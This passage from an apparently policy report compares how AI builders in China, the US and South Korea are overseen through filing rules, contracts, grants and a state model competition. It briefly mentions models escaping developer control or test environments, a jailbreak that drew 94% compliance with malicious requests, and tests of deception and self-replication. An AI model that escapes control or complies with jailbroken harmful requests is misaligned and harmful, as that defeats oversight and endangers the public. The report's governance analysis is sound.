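The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities, research institutions and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers universities and laboratories most often, because much of their work never becomes a public service. But the same test applies to every type of institution, so Alibaba can train and test a model internally without filing, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory loses the exemption once it opens a chatbot to the public.

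The exemption leaves a large gap for severe risks, because a model can escape its developer's control, or an employee can steal it, before it is offered to the public. The ethics-review measures partly fill this gap because they apply to research and development, but they rely mostly on the developer's own committee.

The 2023 measures are harder to apply to open weights, because they regulate services and a file of model parameters is not obviously a service. A laboratory that publishes weights but runs no chatbot has a good argument that it need not file, and the company that later builds a chatbot on the model has to file instead. The 2024 document closed part of this gap by directing providers who build on another organisation's model to use one that has been filed. This gave model developers who wanted Chinese customers a reason to file, but it did not address people in other countries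 who downloaded the weights.

The content tests also depend on the provider controlling the finished product. A chatbot company can add blocked keywords and filters around its model and change them after a complaint, but it has no such control when someone runs the weights on their own computer.

Under Article 26, a company that files its chatbot can probably skip the expert ethics review. A laboratory that releases only weights has no filing to use in place of the review, so it should have to undergo one if its model falls into one of the three categories. The laboratory could therefore have a lighter duty under the filing rules but a heavier one under the ethics rules. This depends on officials treating a downloadable language model as something that can influence public opinion, and the measures don't specify whether they should.

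### What the builders have done about severe risks

A state laboratory has published the most detailed Chinese account of how to manage severe risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It assesses a risk by where a model runs, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities the model would need. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", its developer should suspend development or deployment.

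The laboratory also tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line. Most had passed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that many had also passed it for biology and chemistry. No model reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. The cyberattack result is now badly out of date because models have become much better at hacking, but publishing it gave others a result to check against.

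A startup could have written the same framework, though the laboratory had some advantages because it does not depend on income from selling its models and can test competitors' systems as part of its research. The framework is useful for checking models but gives no authority to stop them. It does not bind anyone outside the laboratory, and no outsider appears to have the right to enforce it within the laboratory.

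The companies have been more willing to make safety promises than to publish safety frameworks. Under commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China and signed in December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, promised to test their models, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can do. The international commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 go further, since signatories must define what level of risk is unacceptable and agree not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below that level.

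Zhipu signed in Seoul, and two more Chinese startups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did not. State laboratories could take part, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did. The Shanghai laboratory published a framework without having promised one. Zhipu had promised to publish one by February 2025, but it was not on the list of companies with such policies kept that year by METR, an evaluation group. Neither set of commitments has a penalty for breaking it.

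The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave three Chinese companies similar grades in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Zhipu, a spin-out, and DeepSeek, a startup, each received a D, and Alibaba, a conglomerate, received a D-minus. The institute relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may miss work they keep private.

#### Moonshot's missing hacking data

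Moonshot took one of the more concrete safety steps by any Chinese developer, on a model it planned to give away. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored 48 points higher on hacking than its predecessor. Much of the skill apparently comes from general programming ability, which no developer wants to filter out. A safety measure that cuts a risk by a tenth only slows its growth when the next generation of models more than doubles it.

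Filtering has an important advantage for open-weight models. Downloaders can train away a model's refusals, as the Apertus team recognised, but they need data and skill to restore knowledge that was filtered out of its training. Moonshot acted before it released the weights on 4 November, when it could still affect every copy.

Neither the six headings in the ethics-review measures nor the 31 risks in the 2024 document mention hacking data. Moonshot may have removed this material out of concern, to reassure foreign customers, or because an official privately asked it to. It could put the material back in its next model without breaking an explicit rule in either text.

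#### What investors learned about Zhipu

Zhipu's listing forced it to publish more about its finances than DeepSeek, Moonshot or either laboratory has had to. In 2024 it lost 2.96 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million, and spent about seven times its revenue on research and development. In the first half of 2025 it used up roughly 327 million yuan a month. Its cash, short-term investments and bank credit came to 8.9 billion yuan in October 2025, enough for a little over two years at that rate. An overseer seeking to influence Zhipu could use these figures to judge how much it needs new investors.

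The listing also revealed that about 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from models installed on customers' own systems, where the company has much less chance to notice misuse than on its own servers. Zhipu also disclosed that the United States had put it on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology, in January 2025. It told investors that this had done no serious damage because it had not relied on the restricted items. WireScreen notes that the United States added BAAI to the same list two months later, so the restrictions apply to both a publicly traded company and a state laboratory.

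Hong Kong's listing rules are meant to protect investors, so they cover a safety failure only if it threatens the share price. They required Zhipu to disclose its losses, owners and business risks, but not to test whether its GLM models could help someone build a weapon.

DeepSeek, which has no public shareholders, disclosed some safety information through peer review. It added details about safety to its paper on the R1 model after questions from *Nature*'s reviewers, and the journal published the paper in September 2025. The reviewers could have kept the paper out of the journal, but they could not have stopped the model's release, because its weights had been public since January.

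### Can the state simply give an order?

These legal differences may not matter, because there is good evidence that Chinese officials can put pressure on any builder. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips delayed a model. StepFun gave up its foreign holding company in April 2026, according to WireScreen, while regulators were pressing companies to abandon such structures. Both the largest conglomerate and a founder-controlled startup had to respond to officials, whether or not the state held shares in them.

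But these interventions served financial stability, industrial policy and control over capital. It is hard to find public evidence that officials have used the same power against a model because of severe risks. They may have done so in private, since an informal order needs no published decision. Without a public record, though, outsiders can't count on officials to use this power and would struggle to learn from how they use it.

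The enforcement that officials publicise mostly concerns content and everyday abuse. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included face-swapping and "undressing" apps, missing labels and rumours. This enforcement addresses real harms but gives companies little guidance on whether their next models should help with a cyberattack.

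DeepSeek's models suggest how such priorities affect companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models in September 2025 and found that, under a common jailbreak, the most secure one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The DeepSeek models were also much more likely to repeat misleading Chinese government narratives. The centre is not neutral, because it belongs to the department that restricts China's access to chips. It also ran the downloaded weights without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. Still, the results are what one would expect if DeepSeek treated safety as passing the regulator's tests, and so controlled political content well in its official product but built little protection into the weights.

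Moonshot's filtering and the Shanghai framework are reasons not to take this point too far. Official attention is also widening. In September 2025 the standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance rather than law. Chinese experts continue to stress the need for innovation as well. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the Tsinghua professor Liang Zheng calling for rules that encourage innovation and accept failure.

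If Beijing decided to restrict dangerous models, it could do so most easily at the state laboratories. In February 2025 the news magazine The Wire China listed 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. According to WireScreen, seven are members of the Communist Party. Six of the seven are officials or laboratory directors, and the other is a chief executive. Party discipline gives the state another way to control them, besides budgets and appointments. The Institute of Physics circulated the new ethics measures in a newsletter on clean conduct, which also covered misconduct by officials. A founder like Liang Wenfeng, who holds four-fifths of his company, would be harder to replace than a laboratory director, but he needs permission to run a public chatbot and, like other developers, a supply of chips.

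## United States national laboratories and research grants: conditions attached to public money

The United States government owns its national laboratories but hires outside organisations to run nearly all of them. It therefore oversees the laboratories largely through contracts, much as it oversees university research through grants. Officials can use either to require safety measures before work starts, as they have for years with dangerous biological research. The order that launched the government's main programme for AI in science does not require such measures for AI models.

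### Who runs a national laboratory

Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and the department's own staff run the other. The University of California operates Lawrence Berkeley, and a Honeywell subsidiary operates Sandia. An AI researcher at a national laboratory may therefore work for a public university or a large corporation, although the same department oversees both.

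Congress funds the laboratories each year and can forbid particular uses of the money. Since 1996, for example, it has barred the health department from funding research that destroys human embryos. It could also bar the laboratories from training a large model without outside testing. But Congress writes these restrictions months in advance and has to renew them every year, so they work better as general rules than as decisions about one model.

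The Energy Department can set rules for its laboratories faster through their contracts than through a new law. Each contract lists the departmental orders that the contractor must follow. A standard clause lets the department add orders without the contractor's consent, after giving the contractor a chance to assess the effects. The Energy Secretary could therefore issue an order on AI safety and apply it to both Berkeley and Sandia. The department also grades contractors every year, which affects their fees and their chances of an extension. Another standard clause lets the department stop work that endangers the public. Officials wrote that clause with hazards like radiation and chemicals in mind, but it might also cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

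On paper, this is one of the most complete ways to oversee any AI builder, because it is clear who holds the power, what they can demand and what the penalty is. Its weakness is that the department also wants the laboratories to produce results.

The department's inspector general is further removed from that goal and can demand documents, audit a laboratory and report to Congress, but cannot halt a project. The office's independence depends on the president, who can dismiss its head. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general across the government without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

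### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it in ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train "scientific foundation models" (large models for fields such as biology or materials science) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments, partly in robotic laboratories.

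The programme has grown quickly under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. It had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the whole programme at $5 billion and reports that the two New Mexico laboratories lead 13 projects, including some on fusion energy and nuclear fuel.

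Most of these projects are probably too small to produce a frontier model. The department chose 12 larger projects in October, and *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts their combined funding at $159 million, or about $13 million each. However, the department announced in October 2025 that Nvidia and Oracle would help build a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Swiss team trained Apertus on about 4,000 chips.

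Power Magazine reports that in December 2025 the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia.

The executive order sets conditions on security but none on model safety. The department must follow federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to users. Partners must comply with privacy and export-control law. The order does not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, or specify test results that would prevent a model's release. The department must report to the president each year on topics including the platform's capabilities, scientific results and partnerships, but the report is not required to cover risks from the models.

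Vetting users improves safety by keeping out some people who would misuse the platform. Like the American chip controls, it does not prevent an authorised team from training a dangerous model by accident. That could happen, since biotechnology is one of the order's six named priority areas.

The department could still include safety terms in the standard partnership and model-sharing agreements that it must develop under the order. A single clause could apply to most of the leading American developers, but it would cover only their joint work with the laboratories. A company that disliked the clause could withdraw without losing its main business.

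The Department of Energy would at least know what to ask for, because its National Nuclear Security Administration has been testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. The agency has staff who can check a frontier model, but they work for a department that is now building models too.

Congress's control over the Genesis Mission depends on where the money comes from. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Officials could easily avoid a restriction that Congress attached only to the programme's own budget if they could pay for AI projects out of general research budgets.

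### Grants and computing time for AI

Public money also pays for models outside the national laboratories. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $75 million to a project to build open models for science. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, leads the project, and Nvidia added $77 million.

The award gives NSF influence over a private developer, because federal grant rules already let an agency withhold payments or end an award if the recipient breaks its terms. NSF could use this power for safety by making an instalment depend on outside testing before each release. But Nvidia provides half the money, so the institute might turn to corporate funding instead if it strongly disliked a demand.

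The National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time instead of cash. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot in January 2024, using computers and software from companies and other agencies. NSF could ask applicants for a safety plan, as the Swiss supercomputing centre could have asked Apertus's developers for one.

The pilot's first call for proposals favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This encouraged teams to study safety but did not set rules for how they handled their own models. A project on protecting chatbots from manipulation could win computing time and then release a model that was easy to misuse.

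### How a condition works in biology

American funders have much more experience attaching conditions to dangerous biological research than to AI research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) traces concern about such biological research to studies in 2011 and 2012, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), of how the H5N1 bird flu virus spreads between animals through the air. After those studies and several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, initially affecting 18 projects.

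A later policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, Trump signed an order that required officials to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. It also ended funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern", and required agencies to include penalties for violations in every life-science grant and contract. NIH then told the researchers it funded to halt any work that might qualify, as Lathrop GPM's *Trump executive order restricts funding for dangerous gain of function research* explains.

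The new policy was due within 120 days but came out more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a review for projects that might turn into it:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the planned work meets either description and confirms the answer in writing.
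2. If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits before the application goes in. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Another official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful.
3. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer. If it is interested in the project, it asks for a full risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and sends both to a single federal review body.
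4. The review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides whether to fund the project.
5. If the agency pays, the plan becomes part of the terms of the award. The institution's committee checks the work at least once a year. A researcher who finds that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.
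6. If the researcher or institution breaks the rules, the agency can withdraw the money and bar them from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The last step gives institutions a reason to comply with the others. An agency may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, so a violation in one laboratory could put a whole university's life-science funding at risk.

People outside the agency may also be able to start enforcement. Recipients must agree that following the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly deceives the government about a material fact to obtain money is liable for up to three times the government's loss. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

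#### Problems with the biology policy

The first step relies on researchers to recognise and admit that their own work is dangerous. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the applications in which researchers said their work was not dangerous. Even that risk of having a false answer audited is unattractive to most universities, because they could lose five years of funding.

Researchers may struggle to answer correctly because the policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules focused on listed pathogens or those that could cause a pandemic. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation consider the wording vague. A vague condition may stop the wrong research. In 2025, NIH suspended about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable.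 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged work on hold until the review body and detailed guidance were in place.

The review body is not fully independent of the government. Funding agencies set it up, and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. An agency can ask for a review within 30 days if it considers a project critical to national security, and officials may be most eager to approve such projects. The EBRC (2025), a consortium of researchers in engineering biology, had asked for a right of appeal and freedom from political influence. The policy provides no appeal, though it leaves the detailed procedures to the review body.

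Political influence over grants is a legitimate concern. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and that judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts. The power to withdraw money for safety reasons also lets officials punish research they dislike, so a funder needs to state in advance what would lead it to withdraw money.

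### Why privately funded research mostly escaped

Funding conditions bind only those who accept the money, so they do not apply to a company that takes no federal funds. The Common Rule on human subjects has the same limit. Laws that regulate an activity directly can apply regardless of who funds it. For example, anyone who wants to keep certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government.

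Previous policies had not covered dangerous research conducted without federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The May 2025 order gave officials 180 days to write a strategy for limiting and tracking such research, and to propose legislation for anything they lacked the power to do. But the July 2026 policy says only that Congress would need to act to stop such research entirely, and that a working group will look into further measures.

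The policy also covers some privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must report potentially dangerous research to its main federal funder even when someone else pays for it. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar safeguards, though failing to do so could count against it if it later applies for federal money.

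The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would create a board to review high-risk research proposed for federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2. The board would still have no authority over research that companies paid for themselves.

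The policy's definition of a research institution includes companies as well as universities, and whether an institution has to follow the policy depends mainly on whether it receives federal money. A biotechnology company with an NIH grant is covered, for example, but a private university without federal funding is not.

Another reason AI models fall outside the policy is that it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when used to design new biological agents, unless a "country or entity of concern" is involved. The rules apply once researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent based on such a design. A national laboratory could therefore train a model to design viruses without breaking the ban, even though the policy explicitly covers researchers at contractor-run laboratories. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not give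 it the power to stop a project.

### A condition for AI grants

The biology rules would need some changes to work for AI, because a team often learns what its model can do only after training. A grant could require a safety plan before training, based on the planned compute and data, and a second review before release, which Stanford's process lacks. The terms should specify the tests, the results that would block release and the person who decides. They should also cover corporate partners and spin-outs, because otherwise a university could avoid the second review by passing a model to a company.

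Biology is also a warning about how much time compliance can take. Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight* cites reports that federally funded scientists spend over 40% of their time meeting requirements. Most academic AI models are far too weak to justify adding to that burden. A funder could exempt small models and concentrate on the few that use substantial compute or training data on hazardous subjects.

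The UK could try this. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reported in June that laboratories at the University of Oxford and University College London would receive £60 million. The funder can negotiate conditions most easily before it pays, but it could also add them when it renews an award or provides more computing time. The sum is tiny by frontier companies' standards, but it could support models that others build on. Attaching conditions to it would let the UK learn which ones work before it offers a university enough computing power to train something more dangerous.

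Conditions of this kind would miss most frontier models, because the leading companies pay for their own training. To cover those models, a government has to pass a law or attach conditions to something else the companies need, such as chips, federal contracts or access to its laboratories.

### What the public can find out

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it does not apply directly to private AI companies. The contractor that runs a national laboratory is not an agency either, but laboratory contracts make most of the records it produces government property, and the Energy Department's rules open such records to requests. Someone could therefore request the record of a safety test of a Genesis model even if the only copy was on a Honeywell subsidiary's computer.

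The department may refuse if one of the act's nine exemptions applies. Several readily apply to AI work, including those for classified information, trade secrets and other confidential business information, and internal advice before a decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Joint research agreements can also keep some results confidential for up to five years, far longer than a frontier model usually remains among the most advanced. The records an outsider is most likely to obtain are unclassified test results for a model that the laboratory built alone.

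Grants open fewer records to the public. People can request what the Allen Institute for AI sends to NSF, subject to the same exemptions, but not the institute's own files. State public-records laws usually cover state universities, though many of these laws protect unfinished research from disclosure.

A funder can make these laws more useful by requiring reports. NIH's current biosafety guidelines require institutions to report serious accidents in genetic research, and the public can obtain the reports through the Freedom of Information Act (NIH, 2026). If AI grants required similar reports when a model escaped its test environment or someone stole its weights, outsiders could learn of incidents that a private company might not disclose.

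### Suing a public builder

State universities have a legal protection that companies lack. Sovereign immunity generally prevents people from suing a state for damages in federal court without its consent, and courts usually treat a public university as part of the state. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed this immunity for copyright claims. An author whose pirated book was in a company's training data can sue the company for damages, but if a state university had used the same copy, the author could probably only ask a federal court to order its officials to stop. Most states allow some personal injury claims against them in their own courts, often with a limit on compensation.

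A state university can keep its immunity from lawsuits when it runs a national laboratory. A physicist sued the University of California over a job at Lawrence Livermore, which the university then ran. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that the university kept its immunity even though the federal government had promised to cover any damages. A company that includes the university as a partner now runs Livermore, and it would have a much weaker claim to immunity. The change of contractor therefore affected whom an injured person could sue, although the laboratory's federal owner and purpose stayed the same.

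The federal government also has immunity, but the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue it over negligence by federal employees. The act excludes contractors, which run most national laboratories, so a person harmed by one of those laboratories would have to sue the operator. The act also excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. If officials weighed a model's scientific value against its risks and chose to release it, a court would probably dismiss a claim that they had chosen badly.

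A binding safety rule can expose the federal government to lawsuits if officials ignore it. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory duty. A rule that no federal laboratory may release a model without a particular test could therefore give injured people a claim if officials skipped the test.

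Both the Genesis order and the biology order state that they create no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so an outsider could not use them to make an agency test a model or cut off a reckless grantee. Courts are also reluctant to review an agency's decision not to enforce its rules. A funding condition is therefore a powerful tool for the funder, but outsiders can do almost nothing with it if the funder chooses not to act.

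### Should governments build frontier models together?

Some researchers want the state to play a much larger part in building frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies, the United States and US allies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. It would begin with a pilot, receive more investment if that succeeded, and eventually take in the remaining frontier projects. Members would gain access to scarce AI chips.

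Belfield expects training costs to rise until only the richest companies and states can afford them. If so, the realistic alternatives to an allied project are projects run by technology giants or by single countries. He argues that an allied project could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than either. It could put training in a few heavily guarded facilities, where the weights would be harder to steal. It would also have less reason to rush a release to beat a competitor, at least while its members were ahead of everyone outside.

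The main objection is that, as in Abu Dhabi, the state would be judging its own model. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian reactors and to regulate their safety. Critics came to believe that the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and created a separate body to regulate civilian reactors.

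The Department of Energy continued to supervise its own nuclear weapons sites, for the most part. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to inspect them. The board can't order a site to close, but the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations. A similar board for AI at the national laboratories would improve on an inspector general, because its staff could specialise in judging models, but it would still lack the power to stop a model.

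Belfield also proposes national regulators that could approve training runs in advance and an international agency to monitor national rules. If these bodies could inspect the joint project and refuse its training runs, the builder would no longer be judging itself. Allied governments might also check one another, though they would all want a return on their investment.

If the project absorbed the remaining ones, outside checking would be harder, because regulators would have no rival developer to compare it with and most of the experts they could hire would have worked on it. Governments would therefore do better to set up the regulator before the project becomes large. Congress took 20 years to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power, and an AI project could train many generations of models in that time.

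## South Korea: a state competition that funds companies

American agencies attach conditions to public money mainly when it goes to universities and laboratories, whereas South Korea has attached them to support for some of its largest companies. In the Independent AI Foundation Model project, the Ministry of Science and ICT gives competing teams chips and data, sets the terms, and drops at least one team after each round. It dropped a team led by Naver, the country's biggest internet company, for breaking a rule on national independence in AI, but it has no comparable rule on safety.

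### What the teams receive and what they owe

The project began in June 2025, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). It aimed to produce a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. In August the ministry chose five teams, all led by companies: SK Telecom and LG AI Research, which belong to two of the country's largest conglomerates; Naver Cloud; NC AI, which belongs to a video-game publisher; and Upstage, a startup. The Asia Business Daily lists five unsuccessful bids, including one led by KAIST, a public science and technology university.

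Universities could still join as partners, as Seoul National University and KAIST did on SK Telecom's team. ETRI, the state institute for electronics and telecommunications, joined NC AI's team and had a large share of the work. ETRI says its researchers trained a model with 100 billion parameters using chips and data from two government agencies. But the ministry judged each team as a whole, so ETRI lost its place when NC AI did badly.

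The support consisted mostly of things that AI developers find hard to buy. The ministry set aside 10 billion won for data that all the teams could use, 20 billion won for broadcast video, and 2.8 billion won for each team's own datasets. It also paid the salaries of researchers Upstage recruited abroad. Three teams received either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received none at first, because the ministry was renting chips from them for the other teams.

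The ministry later increased the support to about 1,000 B200s per team. Renting that many for six months costs roughly 40 billion won ($30 million), according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*.

In return, each team has to produce a new model every round, hand over a technical report and training logs, and build a website where testers can try the model. The ministry also gave teams credit for promising to let other companies use their models commercially. This helps Korean businesses, but it encourages teams to release weights that the ministry can't recall if it later drops a team.

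### The rule that removed Naver

The ministry had planned to drop one team in January 2026 but dropped two. It dropped NC AI because its scores were too low, and Naver Cloud because its model failed the independence test, even though its scores were high enough.

According to Digital Today, the project defines an independent model as one developed in Korea "from model design to pre-training", not a fine-tuned version of a foreign model. Teams could use open-source designs, but they had to reset the weights and train them again. They also had to be free of outside control and follow the licences of anything they borrowed.

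Naver had used open-source encoders, the components that turn video and sound into a form a language model can process. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the problem was that Naver had not trained them from newly reset weights, rather than their licences. The first version of K2 Think, which MBZUAI built on Alibaba's Qwen, would have failed the same test.

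This case is one of the clearest examples of a funding condition working on a private AI developer. The ministry had published a definition before the teams applied. Ten outside experts could check compliance because they had the technical reports and training logs. The penalty was removal from the competition, and the ministry imposed it on a large company whose scores would otherwise have kept it in.

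The rule was not perfectly clear. The published definition doesn't mention encoders, and Naver could reasonably have thought that borrowing a component was different from fine-tuning a foreign model. But Naver accepted the decision and chose not to compete for the place when the ministry reopened it. Motif Technologies, a startup that had failed to win a place in 2025, was selected instead.

When Naver was removed from the competition, it lost its public support and its official status as a national AI developer, but it could still improve its model and offer it to customers. If removal were also the penalty for failing a safety condition, a company that failed could do the same, so the ministry would need to test models before their release, not only at the end of a round.

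### Who won the second round

In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif and kept the other three teams. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full results. The numbers in brackets are the maximum scores, and the second column shows scores on a benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body.

| Team | Artificial Analysis index (25) | NIA benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
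|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif's model scored by far the highest on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points to LG's 31. *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) points out that converting the index to a 25-point scale shrank this 16-point lead to about four. Motif then lost more than that in the user tests, in which 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public rated the models from 1 to 5. Without the user scores, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points out of 75, and LG last with 50.1.

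Motif objected that users who knew which company had made each model might have favoured famous names. This is plausible, though users may instead have found Motif's website harder to use. The ministry published the detailed scores after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. It rejected the objection on 11 September and said it would explain its reasons later.

An appeal process and published scores make it harder for officials to remove a company for reasons they can't defend, though an appeal is less useful when officials give their reasons after the decision. American researchers have no appeal under the new biology policy.

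### How much safety counted

The ministry scored safety only as part of a benchmark worth 10 points out of 100, which also covered mathematics, knowledge and the understanding of long texts. NIA and the state's AI Safety Institute ran the benchmark's reliability and safety tests in January.

By August the NIA benchmark was worth 15 points and covered eight areas: mathematics, general knowledge, long texts, carrying out tasks, Korean, reliability, safety and social safety. If all eight had counted equally, safety and social safety together would have been worth 3.75 points. The real weights are not public. They were probably unequal, because Upstage had the highest raw total on the benchmark but SK Telecom had the highest converted score.

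With equal weights, either SK Telecom or Upstage could have scored zero in both safety areas and still finished ahead of Motif. Safety did not decide Motif's elimination, because full marks on the entire NIA benchmark would have raised its total only to 68.1, still below LG's.

LG did relatively well on safety, but the ministry did not publish each team's safety score, so outsiders can't tell whether any team lost points for an unsafe model. They also can't tell whether the safety questions covered severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon, or mostly offensive language.

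The outside experts could also reward safety. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that LG got credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. But the experts' official criteria were technology, results and wider benefits. A strong business plan could make up for weak safety work, but not for a breach of the independence rule like Naver's.

The first round's safety testing also had a conflict of interest. The AI Safety Institute opened in 2024 as part of ETRI, which was helping NC AI build one of the competing models. There is no sign that this helped NC AI, which the ministry dropped from the competition. The institute would still need more independence from ETRI if a team could be eliminated based on its findings.

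The ministry could fix most of this without a new law by publishing a minimum safety standard, having the institute test each model before release, and removing any team that failed, regardless of its other results. It could do so in the third round. In October the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that officials were still discussing the criteria with the companies and would ask them to confirm in writing that they understood the final version (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*). But companies that help write the criteria have little reason to suggest one that could eliminate them.

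### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, came into force in January 2026. It applies to companies, other organisations, individuals and government bodies that develop AI or offer AI products as a business. It also covers foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users. A conglomerate, a startup and a state institute would therefore have the same duties if they sold the same model. A university that used its model only for research might have no duties under the Act.

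The Act's safety duties apply to the largest systems. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For the duties to apply, a system must also be among the most advanced and pose a serious risk to life, safety or basic rights.

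The teams in the competition are unlikely to reach that line with state chips alone. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision often used for training, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of the maximum. In six months, or about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, 1,000 chips would therefore provide

1,000 × 0.4 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

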